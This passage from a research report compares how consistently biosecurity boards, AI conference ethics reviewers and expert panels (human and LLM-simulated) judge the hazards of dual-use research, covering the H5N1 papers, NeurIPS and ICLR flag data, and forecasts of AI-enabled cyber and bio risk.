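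To reduce this kind of disagreement, Greene and colleagues suggest giving reviewers basic public information about potential attackers, such as roughly how many people have the relevant laboratory skills. This could narrow the range of estimates, though there is little evidence on what such people intend to do. Describing the project better will not help, because reviewers do not disagree about the description.

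*Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017), a second paper by the same team, used a Delphi study to ask experts about laboratory research on biological threats for defensive purposes. The study supported the need for both this research and continued oversight, but it also found that experts needed to discuss further what would count as a "red line", meaning research that nobody should do.

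Panel results can also hide disagreement among the panelists. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* (2026) describes another Delphi study, in which experts tended to worry most about naturally occurring pathogens, then about accidental releases of natural pathogens, then about deliberate releases of them. This ranking describes the group's general tendency, and we would need the members' separate answers to know whether any two of them would judge the same project alike.

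### Two verdicts on the same bird flu research

In late 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers describing laboratory-modified H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for humans. One paper came from Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by then had died.

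The board recommended publishing the general conclusions but omitting the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The government would try to set up a secure way to share the details with scientists who needed them. Board members explained their unanimous decision in a January 2012 article, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and judged that full publication would do more harm than good.

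In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, some of them directly involved in the research or its publication. They reviewed the same two papers but came to a different conclusion, preferring full disclosure on public health grounds. They decided that leaving out the details would not work. The methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, and nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the details only with the right people.

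The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

| | Whole board, late 2011 | Majority, March 2012 | Minority, March 2012 |
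|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the details? | Yes, for both papers | No, for both papers | Yes, for Fouchier's; less so for Kawaoka's |
| Would the details help public health? | Most of the benefit comes from the basic result | They may improve surveillance and preparation | Perhaps, but probably not soon |
| Recommendation | Withhold details of both | Publish both | Publish Kawaoka's, withhold Fouchier's |

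By the second meeting, the researchers had clarified their results and added data. The board also heard unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in nature, received a classified security briefing, and discussed the findings with the researchers. Members had become more worried about the harm secrecy would do, since other countries might think the United States was withholding information they needed to prepare for an outbreak. The February meeting had also raised doubts about the compromise of sharing the details privately.

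Only some of these changes concern hazard. A member who thought the papers were as dangerous as before could reasonably have switched sides because private sharing no longer looked practical. But the majority also changed its mind about the danger. In January, board members had written that one of the teams had made a virus that spread between mammals and remained highly pathogenic (able to cause severe disease). In March, the majority concluded that neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he believed the board had reversed its position because it had come to understand the public health implications better.

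The six dissenters read the revised Fouchier paper as describing such a virus and called its data "immediately and directly enabling". The majority found the data "not immediately enabling". All 18 voting members had the same manuscript, and the board had questioned its author. They disagreed largely about what the experiments had shown, which should be the easiest part of a hazard judgment for experts to settle.

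A 12-to-6 vote reflects less agreement than it may seem to. Only 81 of the 153 possible pairs of voting members voted the same way, so two members picked at random would have agreed 53% of the time. The members were still this divided after discussing the paper.

The case is a poor test of whether a panel gives consistent answers, because the board judged different material the second time. It does support Greene and colleagues' point about questioning researchers, since the researchers' clarifications seem to have mattered a great deal. It also shows that a unanimous judgement can be reversed quickly. Within about four months, the board went from agreeing unanimously that the details of Kawaoka's paper should be withheld to agreeing unanimously that they should be published. A conference that had consulted the board only once would have received a unanimous answer at either point.

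### The argument over who advised the board

One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, blamed how officials had organized the March meeting. In a leaked letter, he wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. He objected that the experts who explained how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research, and that the board's decision would affect them. He also called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter. Osterholm's research center publishes CIDRAP News, but the outlet also covered the official reply in detail.

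Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) answered that the meeting was not designed to produce any particular outcome. According to *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012), she said the board's task was to assess the revised papers and new data, not to reconsider its verdict on the originals. Officials had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and had found no comments from Osterholm. Many members had told her that the security briefing was thorough and helpful.

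The public record does not show whether different speakers would have changed any votes, and nobody took a separate rating from each member before the March presentations, so the speakers' influence can't be measured. The experiment on adversarial allegiance, in which a short meeting with a supposed lawyer shifted forensic experts' scores, makes Osterholm's complaint about interested experts plausible. But the people who know most about a new technique are usually those who work with it, and excluding them would have left the board less able to judge what the papers enabled. Hearing them as witnesses while disinterested experts check their claims, as Osterholm wanted, would keep their knowledge and reduce the risk of bias.

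On 20 April, NIH's director announced that he and the US health secretary agreed with the board's new recommendation (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* later published Fouchier's.

### When almost every paper passes

Reviews of dual-use biology rarely end with a refusal to publish. Between 2005 and 2012 the board reviewed six manuscripts, including the two on H5N1, and all six eventually appeared in print. *Nature* told the National Academies that it had sought a technical assessment of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and had rejected none because of risk. The American Society for Microbiology reported that 0.04% of the manuscripts submitted to its journals each year mention agents on the DURC list, and that it rejected none solely for DURC.

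Refusals are so rare that percent agreement on final decisions would be almost useless for judging how reviewers handle the few difficult papers. The National Academies noted that some people see the small number of cases as a sign that there is little to worry about, while others think reviewers are missing problematic work. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, who had signed the board's January 2012 article, said that neither reviewers nor journal editors are properly trained to spot it.

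Later evidence occasionally tests part of a judgment. In 2013, researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, but withheld genetic information about it because they knew of no antidote. Scientists later found that existing antitoxins worked. The decision to withhold the information was reasonable given what the researchers knew, but it rested partly on a mistaken belief, which laboratory work could correct without anyone misusing the result.

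## How AI conference reviewers flag the same papers

AI conferences review thousands of papers a year, many more than the biosecurity board ever saw. In 2021 NeurIPS had two separate committees review each of 882 submissions, which makes it possible to count how often both flagged the same paper. But most of the flags had nothing to do with misuse, and conferences use flags in different ways.

### From a flag to a decision

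At NeurIPS, a paper can be flagged for ethics review by a reviewer or by its area chair, who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. The authors can respond to the ethics reviewers' comments. The program chairs, who run the whole review process, decide whether to reject a paper on ethical grounds. Such rejections are rare.

In 2026 NeurIPS told reviewers to request an ethics review only when they were unsure, and to take clear concerns straight to the area chair. One of its examples is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. Some of the most obvious hazards may therefore never reach an ethics reviewer.

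In its 2026 guide, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, asks reviewers whether a paper may violate the conference's Code of Ethics and, if so, why. The area chair, the program chairs and an ethics board resolve the cases of flagged papers together.

Few flags led to detailed discussion in ICLR's 2023 review, according to the conference's own account. The program chairs sorted through 190 flagged papers, and the ethics committee examined at least 20 of them in detail. ICLR gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, since the others were unlikely to be accepted. Five papers had to address the committee's concerns before they could be accepted.

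NeurIPS had similar results in 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected one other paper on ethical grounds.

### The same 882 papers, reviewed twice

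Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. As program chairs in 2021, they duplicated a random 10% of submissions. They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for these papers, split the reviewers at random between the two copies, and gave each copy its own area chair. The committees did not know a second copy existed. When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still under consideration.

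The committees for the original copies flagged 23 papers for ethics review, and those for the duplicates flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had picked papers at random, the lists would have shared about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 / 882). An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the committees were probably responding to actual features of the papers.

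Even so, the overlap is very small. Positive agreement, which is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, was 6 / 45, or about 13%. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it about one time in eight. This estimate is based on just three shared flags, but even at the top of the 95% confidence interval, the second committee would flag only about a third of the papers the first had flagged.

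Neither committee flagged the other 840 papers, so percent agreement was 95.6%. Chance alone would have produced 95.0%, and kappa, which removes chance agreement, was about 0.11:

(0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503) ≈ 0.11

Individual reviewers seldom flagged the same paper either. Bengio and colleagues found that eight of the 9,122 submissions were flagged by more than one reviewer. If each paper had three reviewers who flagged at random at the observed rate, about three papers would have been flagged by more than one.

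The same committees also disagreed about which papers to accept, though less. They made different recommendations on 23% of the papers, while random choices at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35%. The table compares the committees' agreement on ethics flags with their agreement on acceptance and on the rarer recommendation for a talk or "spotlight". The chance figures and kappas are calculated from the published counts.

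| Decision | Original copies | Duplicates | Both | Both, by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag for ethics review | 23 | 22 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| Accept | 206 | 195 | 99 | 45.5 | 0.34 |
| Accept as a talk or spotlight | 29 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The committees agreed no better on which papers were the very best, and so deserved talks, than on which were ethically doubtful. Choosing papers for talks is partly a matter of taste, because the chairs also consider how many people would be interested. But the comparison suggests that ethics is not the only reason for the low kappa on flags. Committees seem inconsistent whenever they have to pick about 3% of a large set of papers.

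### What the flags covered

Only a minority of these flags concerned dangerous research. The form listed seven areas, including bias, privacy, legal compliance and research integrity. The area closest to misuse, "inappropriate potential applications and impact", accounted for 52 of the 265 flagged papers. The share was similar two years later, when NeurIPS counted 76 papers in this category out of 395 flagged in the main track. If the duplicated papers in the experiment had a similar mix, each set of committees flagged only four or five of them for this reason. Beygelzimer and colleagues did not break down the overlap by area, so the experiment provides no estimate of agreement about misuse.

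Reviewers also had little guidance on when to flag. Some reported plagiarism, which the form had wrongly listed as an example of an ethical issue. Others flagged papers because the results were poorly presented.

Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that 115 of 419 flagged papers in the main track came without a category. The organizers checked all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. The review form had no space to explain a flag, so ethics reviewers sometimes struggled to work out the concern. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language processing, avoids this by requiring a justification with every flag.

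The lack of a flag is even harder to interpret. The 2021 form required every reviewer to answer yes or no to the question "Should this paper be sent for ethics review?" A reviewer who answered no might have considered how people could misuse the method and decided it was harmless, thought the authors had already dealt with the danger, or clicked "no" without thinking about it.

### Noticing a hazard and rating it

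To flag a paper, a reviewer must notice a possible problem and judge it serious enough to report. Two reviewers can differ at either step. A prompt may help if one of them never thought of fraud, but if both did and disagree about its importance, they may need a clearer standard.

NeurIPS relies mostly on its ordinary reviewers to flag papers that may raise ethical concerns, and mostly on specialist ethics reviewers to judge those concerns. Its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* describe a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists, which the ethics reviewer should "validate or disprove". Ethics reviewers can also raise new concerns, but normally only about papers that someone has already flagged.

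There is good evidence that ordinary reviewers miss things. Late in the 2021 review, the organizers searched submissions for certain keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, as well as papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Reviewers miss technical problems too. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about papers that only one committee had accepted, some disagreements involved a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that only one committee had found.

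A method ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a rough idea of how many problem papers the committees missed. The estimate assumes that every flag was correct, that all the problem papers were equally easy to spot, and that the committees worked independently. Each committee caught about 13% of the papers the other caught, so it presumably caught about 13% of all the problem papers. That would put the total at about 169 of the 882 (23 × 22 / 3).

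Many flags were mistaken, however. If half of each committee's flags were mistaken, and the committees never mistakenly flagged the same paper, the estimated total falls to about 42 (11.5 × 11 / 3), and each committee caught about a quarter of the problem papers. Both estimates of the total are very uncertain because only three papers were shared. Still, they show that reviewers could miss most of the problem papers even if they always agreed about the ones they noticed.

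The specialists provide some evidence on rating. In 2021, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews. Bengio and colleagues reported that for 61% of such papers at least one specialist saw no ethical issue, and that in 42% of those cases the other specialist did see one. This implies the following split:

| Verdict of the two specialists | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Both saw an issue | 39% |
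| Both saw no issue | 35% |
| One saw an issue and the other did not | 26% |

The specialists therefore agreed on about 74% of the papers. Chance agreement would be about 50%, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. This is not directly comparable to the kappa of 0.11 for flags, because about half the papers the specialists saw had a problem.

If two reviewers each give the right answer 85% of the time and make unrelated errors, their kappa is 0.49 when half the papers have a real issue, but only 0.10 when 3% do. So the gap does not prove that specialists are more consistent than ordinary reviewers, or that rating is easier than noticing. The specialists may also have influenced each other, since they discussed each paper together.

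The two specialists who reviewed each paper agreed less about whether the authors had dealt with the problem. For 82% of the papers, at least one specialist said the authors had not acknowledged the issue, and in 43% of those cases the other said they had acknowledged it adequately. Some of this disagreement may reflect a confusing form. Both specialists saw no issue in 35% of the papers, but in only 18% did both refrain from saying that the authors had failed to acknowledge one. For at least 17% of the papers, therefore, at least one specialist must have reported both that there was no issue and that the authors had not acknowledged it.

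Specialists can also differ over what they are supposed to rate. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 14 reviews, the specialist described the problem as one shared by a whole line of research. One wrote that a paper on image generation inherited the ethical issues of its field by advancing the state of the art. Another, reviewing a different paper on image generators, thought possible misuse was not unique to that kind of model and was no reason to reject the paper.

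Both specialists noticed the hazard, but one held the danger of the whole field against the paper, while the other came closer to judging only what the paper added. They used different baselines for uplift, and a longer list of possible harms would not solve that problem. Biology reviewers in the study by Greene and colleagues still disagreed when they were asked directly about each project's risks.

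Liu and colleagues could read the reviews of rejected papers only if the authors had made them public, so the most serious cases may be missing. In the reviews they read, specialists recommended adding material, such as a discussion of misuse, about ten times as often as removing material. One of the few removals they recommended was of an example of an attack.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, a 2024 report for the Computing Research Association by Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, recommends a separate ethics committee for flagged papers, because ordinary reviewers may not be qualified to assess the issues. Cranor and colleagues accept that these reviewers will fail to flag some papers that need attention. If reviewers flag only a quarter of the hazardous papers, for example, the committee will see only that quarter, however good its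 judgment. Keyword searches can find some of the rest, but only on topics that the organizers already know to be sensitive.

### Flags and resubmissions at ICLR

ICLR publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so researchers can follow what happens after a reviewer flags a paper for ethics concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with ethics flags. The public data for 2021 contained no flags, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

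The conference grew quickly, so this increase does not mean that ICLR papers became ten times more hazardous. By 2026 it had 19,525 valid submissions, and about 5.6% of them received a flag. ICLR (2026) also began to treat undisclosed use of language models as a violation of its Code of Ethics. Some reviewers may have used the flag to report this, although the organizers relied mainly on automated checks to enforce the rule.

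Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers. For most papers, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The researchers chose the papers to cover a range of outcomes rather than at random, but the result fits the pattern at NeurIPS.

They also looked for later versions of the 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and found 446. In 217 of these, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of possible harms. These two groups make up 83% of the later versions. In the other 76, the authors had changed the methods or procedures in question, for example by removing personal identifiers, adding safety tests or restricting access to data.

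Some of the flags may have been mistaken, so the 83% can't be read as the share of authors who ignored a real hazard. The NeurIPS specialists' verdicts suggest that as many as half of the ICLR flags could have been wrong. If half were, about 223 of these papers had a real problem, and the 76 changes could represent up to a third of them. Some authors may have given up on a project because of a flag, and the study could not count them. Some of the 76 may also have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Four researchers sorted the papers into these groups and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they did not report how often they agreed.

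The review histories suggest one reason so little changed. Authors often made concessions during the discussion period, when reviewers could still raise their scores, but left those concessions out of the later version. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, and only three took part. One of them called review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

If a second conference's reviewers repeated ethics flags as rarely as the second committees did at NeurIPS, authors who resubmitted a flagged paper unchanged would avoid another flag about 87% of the time. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern without seeing the first review. Nobody would have to notice the problem again, and conferences would gain a second rating of it.

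## Expert estimates of harm from AI capabilities, and how such forecasts have fared

A conference flag shows at most that a reviewer was worried. Several research groups have instead asked experts to estimate how many people would attempt an attack with an AI model's help, how likely they would be to succeed, and how much damage they would do. Numerical estimates make disagreement much easier to see. They also allow a partial check on accuracy, because they all rest on assumptions about what AI systems can do, and tests soon show whether those assumptions were right.

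### From a test result to a risk estimate

A model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, does not directly measure the harm the model would cause. To estimate that harm, researchers describe one way it could come about and ask experts about each part. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such scenarios for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In one, a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

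The estimate for each scenario has four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack takes several steps, such as getting in, moving through the network and encrypting the files. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the attackers have completed the one before, and the researchers multiply the estimates. If there are five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time. If an AI model raises each chance to 90%, the figure is 59%, so modest help at every step nearly doubles the success rate.

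Researchers first estimate the factors for attackers who get no real help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had a model of a given ability, which the researchers define by the hardest benchmark task the model can solve. For the ransomware scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of ability. The estimates assume that attackers have full access to the model and that defenders do not improve their defenses in response.

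Disagreements about individual factors compound when the factors are multiplied. If one expert's figure is twice another's on all four factors, their final estimates differ 16-fold. If they typically differ twofold on each factor but neither is consistently higher, their final estimates typically differ about fourfold.

### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

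1. Each expert studies the material alone and gives a first estimate with reasons. In the ransomware study this meant four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within the range.
2. The experts see each other's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator.
3. Each expert gives a second, final estimate.
4. The researchers combine the final estimates mathematically.

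The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments. The experts do not have to agree, and the combined result reflects any disagreement that remains. To combine the ransomware estimates, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of totals that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the differences between experts.

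### A two-hour workshop on malware

The same group had earlier tried the protocol on a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) described criminals who use targeted fake emails to get into a large US company. Experts estimated the chance that the criminals would then succeed in creating and deploying malware. The researchers told them that the chance was 25% without AI.

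The measure of AI ability came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts considered five puzzles in order of difficulty, assuming each time that the model could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it.

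Seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question, and the researchers later excluded some answers from two of them, who had misread the question. By the remaining estimates, the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

That second range is wide mainly because the researchers had split the experts into two groups, which came to different conclusions. The table shows each group's lowest and highest individual estimates before and after discussion, for four of the five puzzles. The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows the difference between the two groups' averages in percentage points.

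| Fastest human time for the puzzle | Group A, before and after | Group B, before and after | Gap between groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27–35%, then 28–29% | 25–75%, then 25.5–30% | 12, then 1 |
| 42 minutes | 35–55%, then 35–45% | 25–30%, then 27–28% | 16, then 14 |
| 123 minutes | 30–50%, then 32–45% | 30%, then 30% | 10, then 9 |
| 244 minutes | 40–60%, then 55–60% | 32–35%, then 33% | 18, then 25 |

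Discussion narrowed the differences within each group, but on the 244-minute puzzle it widened the gap between the two groups. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solved such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B pointed out that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that using a model well is a rare skill.

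If the researchers had run only Group B, they would have seen near-perfect agreement on 33% and had no reason to suspect that another group of similar experts would settle on almost 60%. The groups were tiny, so the gap between them could easily have been larger or smaller. But in any panel that discusses before it votes, close agreement may come from the discussion rather than the evidence.

Some of the disagreement came from how experts understood the questions rather than from their views on AI. One member of Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%, which looks more like a misunderstanding cleared up than a change of mind. Experts also asked how good the company's defenses were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, and several had been answering with different assumptions. Some also felt pushed to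 raise their estimate with each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. If this bias raised everyone's estimates in the same way, it would not show up as disagreement.

### Nine experts on ransomware

For the full ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts made their estimates alone in two rounds, with an online workshop in between. The facilitators were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

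The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that each step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. An expert who starts from a 60% chance of success can raise it by two-thirds at most, but an estimate of the number of attackers can rise tenfold. The rest of the difference probably reflects uncertainty about what criminals would do with a model more capable than any they had yet used.

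This complicates hazard review, because technical experts are usually chosen for what they know about the steps in an attack. Knowing how the software works does not help much in estimating how many people would attempt one, which depends on motives, money and fear of arrest.

Discussion narrowed the spread of the experts' estimates here too, but not by much. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared the two rounds of this study and found that their measure of spread fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55.

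Experts also differed in how much less certain they were when their estimates were unusual. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to doubt it and should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues tested this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of the estimates from the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The expert at 0.08 was about as sure of unusual estimates as of ordinary ones. The correlation does not measure accuracy, since an outlier can be right, but the variation means that a confident answer from one expert may be less informative than the same answer from another.

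A few answers were probably mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. With only nine panelists, such mistakes can noticeably shift the result.

### What 272 experts thought about catastrophe

Surveying a much larger panel avoids the problem of small numbers but requires broader questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from September to November 2025. The experts never met, but between rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them.

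The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

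The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe, assuming governments and companies carried on as before, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the uncertainty in that average, not the range of opinion. The average would be 21.5% if every expert said 21.5%, but also if four in five said 5% and the rest said 87.5%.

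Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' overall severity ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, but their probabilities for the catastrophic level diverged widely even after three rounds. Experts disagreed more about dangerous capabilities and other risks with no historical record than about risks such as cybercrime, where they can base estimates on past losses. A laboratory would most want to rely on expert opinion for the risks where experts disagreed more, because the argument for withholding a result usually depends on its worst possible consequences.

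The definition of catastrophe may account for some of the division. At the roughly $9 million per life that US agencies use, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $9 trillion, or 90 times the financial threshold. An expert thinking about money could reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking about deaths, even if they agreed about everything AI would do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

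The estimates may also be too high. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and all of them rated risks in their own fields, so they may have been more worried than their colleagues in general. In earlier forecasting research, subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the danger, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, though each expert had to guess what those efforts would be.

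### Panels simulated by language models

Human panels are slow and expensive. Murray and colleagues got human estimates of AI's effect for only one of their nine cyber scenarios. For the other eight they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

The ransomware scenario allowed a comparison between the simulated panel and the human one. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together gave an increase in total risk that was, in some cases, more than ten times as large for the human experts as for the simulated panel, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

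Murray and colleagues report that the AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but they caution against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the other two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI made attacks less harmful. The researchers attribute this partly to "friction" that the simulated experts expected from unreliable AI tools, and partly to how the simulated experts gave their ranges. The no-AI baseline included a small chance of very large losses, which raised its average. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that left those losses out, so the average fell even where they expected AI to change very little.

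Lorenz and Fritz repeated both cyber studies with panels simulated by two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6. Both simulated panels were closer to Group A than Group B was, but that is reassuring only if Group A was right. In both studies, the simulated and human panels mostly agreed when the AI model being assessed added little to the baseline, and diverged as it became more capable.

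Lorenz and Fritz also asked simulated panels to predict how well various AI agents, whose true scores were known, had done on three hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 missed the true scores by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, much less than simple rules such as guessing the average of the other agents. But across all the models they tested, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the biggest miss was for an agent that had outperformed every agent the panel knew about, and anyone rating a new model that is better than all earlier ones is in the same situation.

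Agreement within a simulated panel means little. In the ransomware study, estimates from different invented experts simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, and by 0.5 after the experts saw a summary of each other's views. When different models simulated the same invented expert, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Most of the variation came from the choice of model, so adding more invented experts to one model adds few independent opinions.

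The simulated panels exposed a flaw in the question. According to the instructions, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those victims pay $550,000 on average. When asked how AI would change the amount paid, four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the written reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human experts' median. Two of the seven people in the malware workshop had also misread their question, which the researchers confirmed only by talking to them afterwards. A trial run with a simulated panel could catch some of these problems before human experts spend weeks on a question.

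### Scoring what experts expected AI to do

We can't tell from these comparisons whether the estimates of harm are right, and for rare harms we may never be able to tell. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack within five years at 50%. Whether or not an attack followed, a single outcome could not show that this estimate was wrong. Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check because there are many of them and their outcomes are known within months or years.

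In recent years, such forecasts have tended to be too low. When FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, came out in November 2024, AI models solved under 2% of its problems, but their scores then rose rapidly. A forecaster who used that first result to predict scores over the next year or two would have greatly underestimated them.

However, forecasts that cover the same few years are not independent tests. If progress was unusually fast in that period, everyone who expected a normal pace would have been wrong for the same reason.

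The same error has appeared in a survey about hazard itself. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, and how that would change if language models gained certain abilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached any of several milestones, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

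Most of the experts did not expect a model to match such a team until after 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 had probably already done so. Individual virologists were even further behind o3. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts it was compared with.

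The experts expected something to happen in the next decade that had already happened by the time the survey came out. By their own reasoning, the relevant estimate of the current risk was therefore 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

### When a capability helps less than expected

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% also depends on a judgment about how much a model that does well on a virology test would help someone cause an epidemic. Righetti (2025) shows what such a judgment involves in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which considers only people acting alone or in very small groups. His model multiplies estimates of how many people have various levels of training, what share of them could make a dangerous virus, how many could carry out an attack without being stopped, how many would try, how likely an epidemic would be to take off, and how many people would die.

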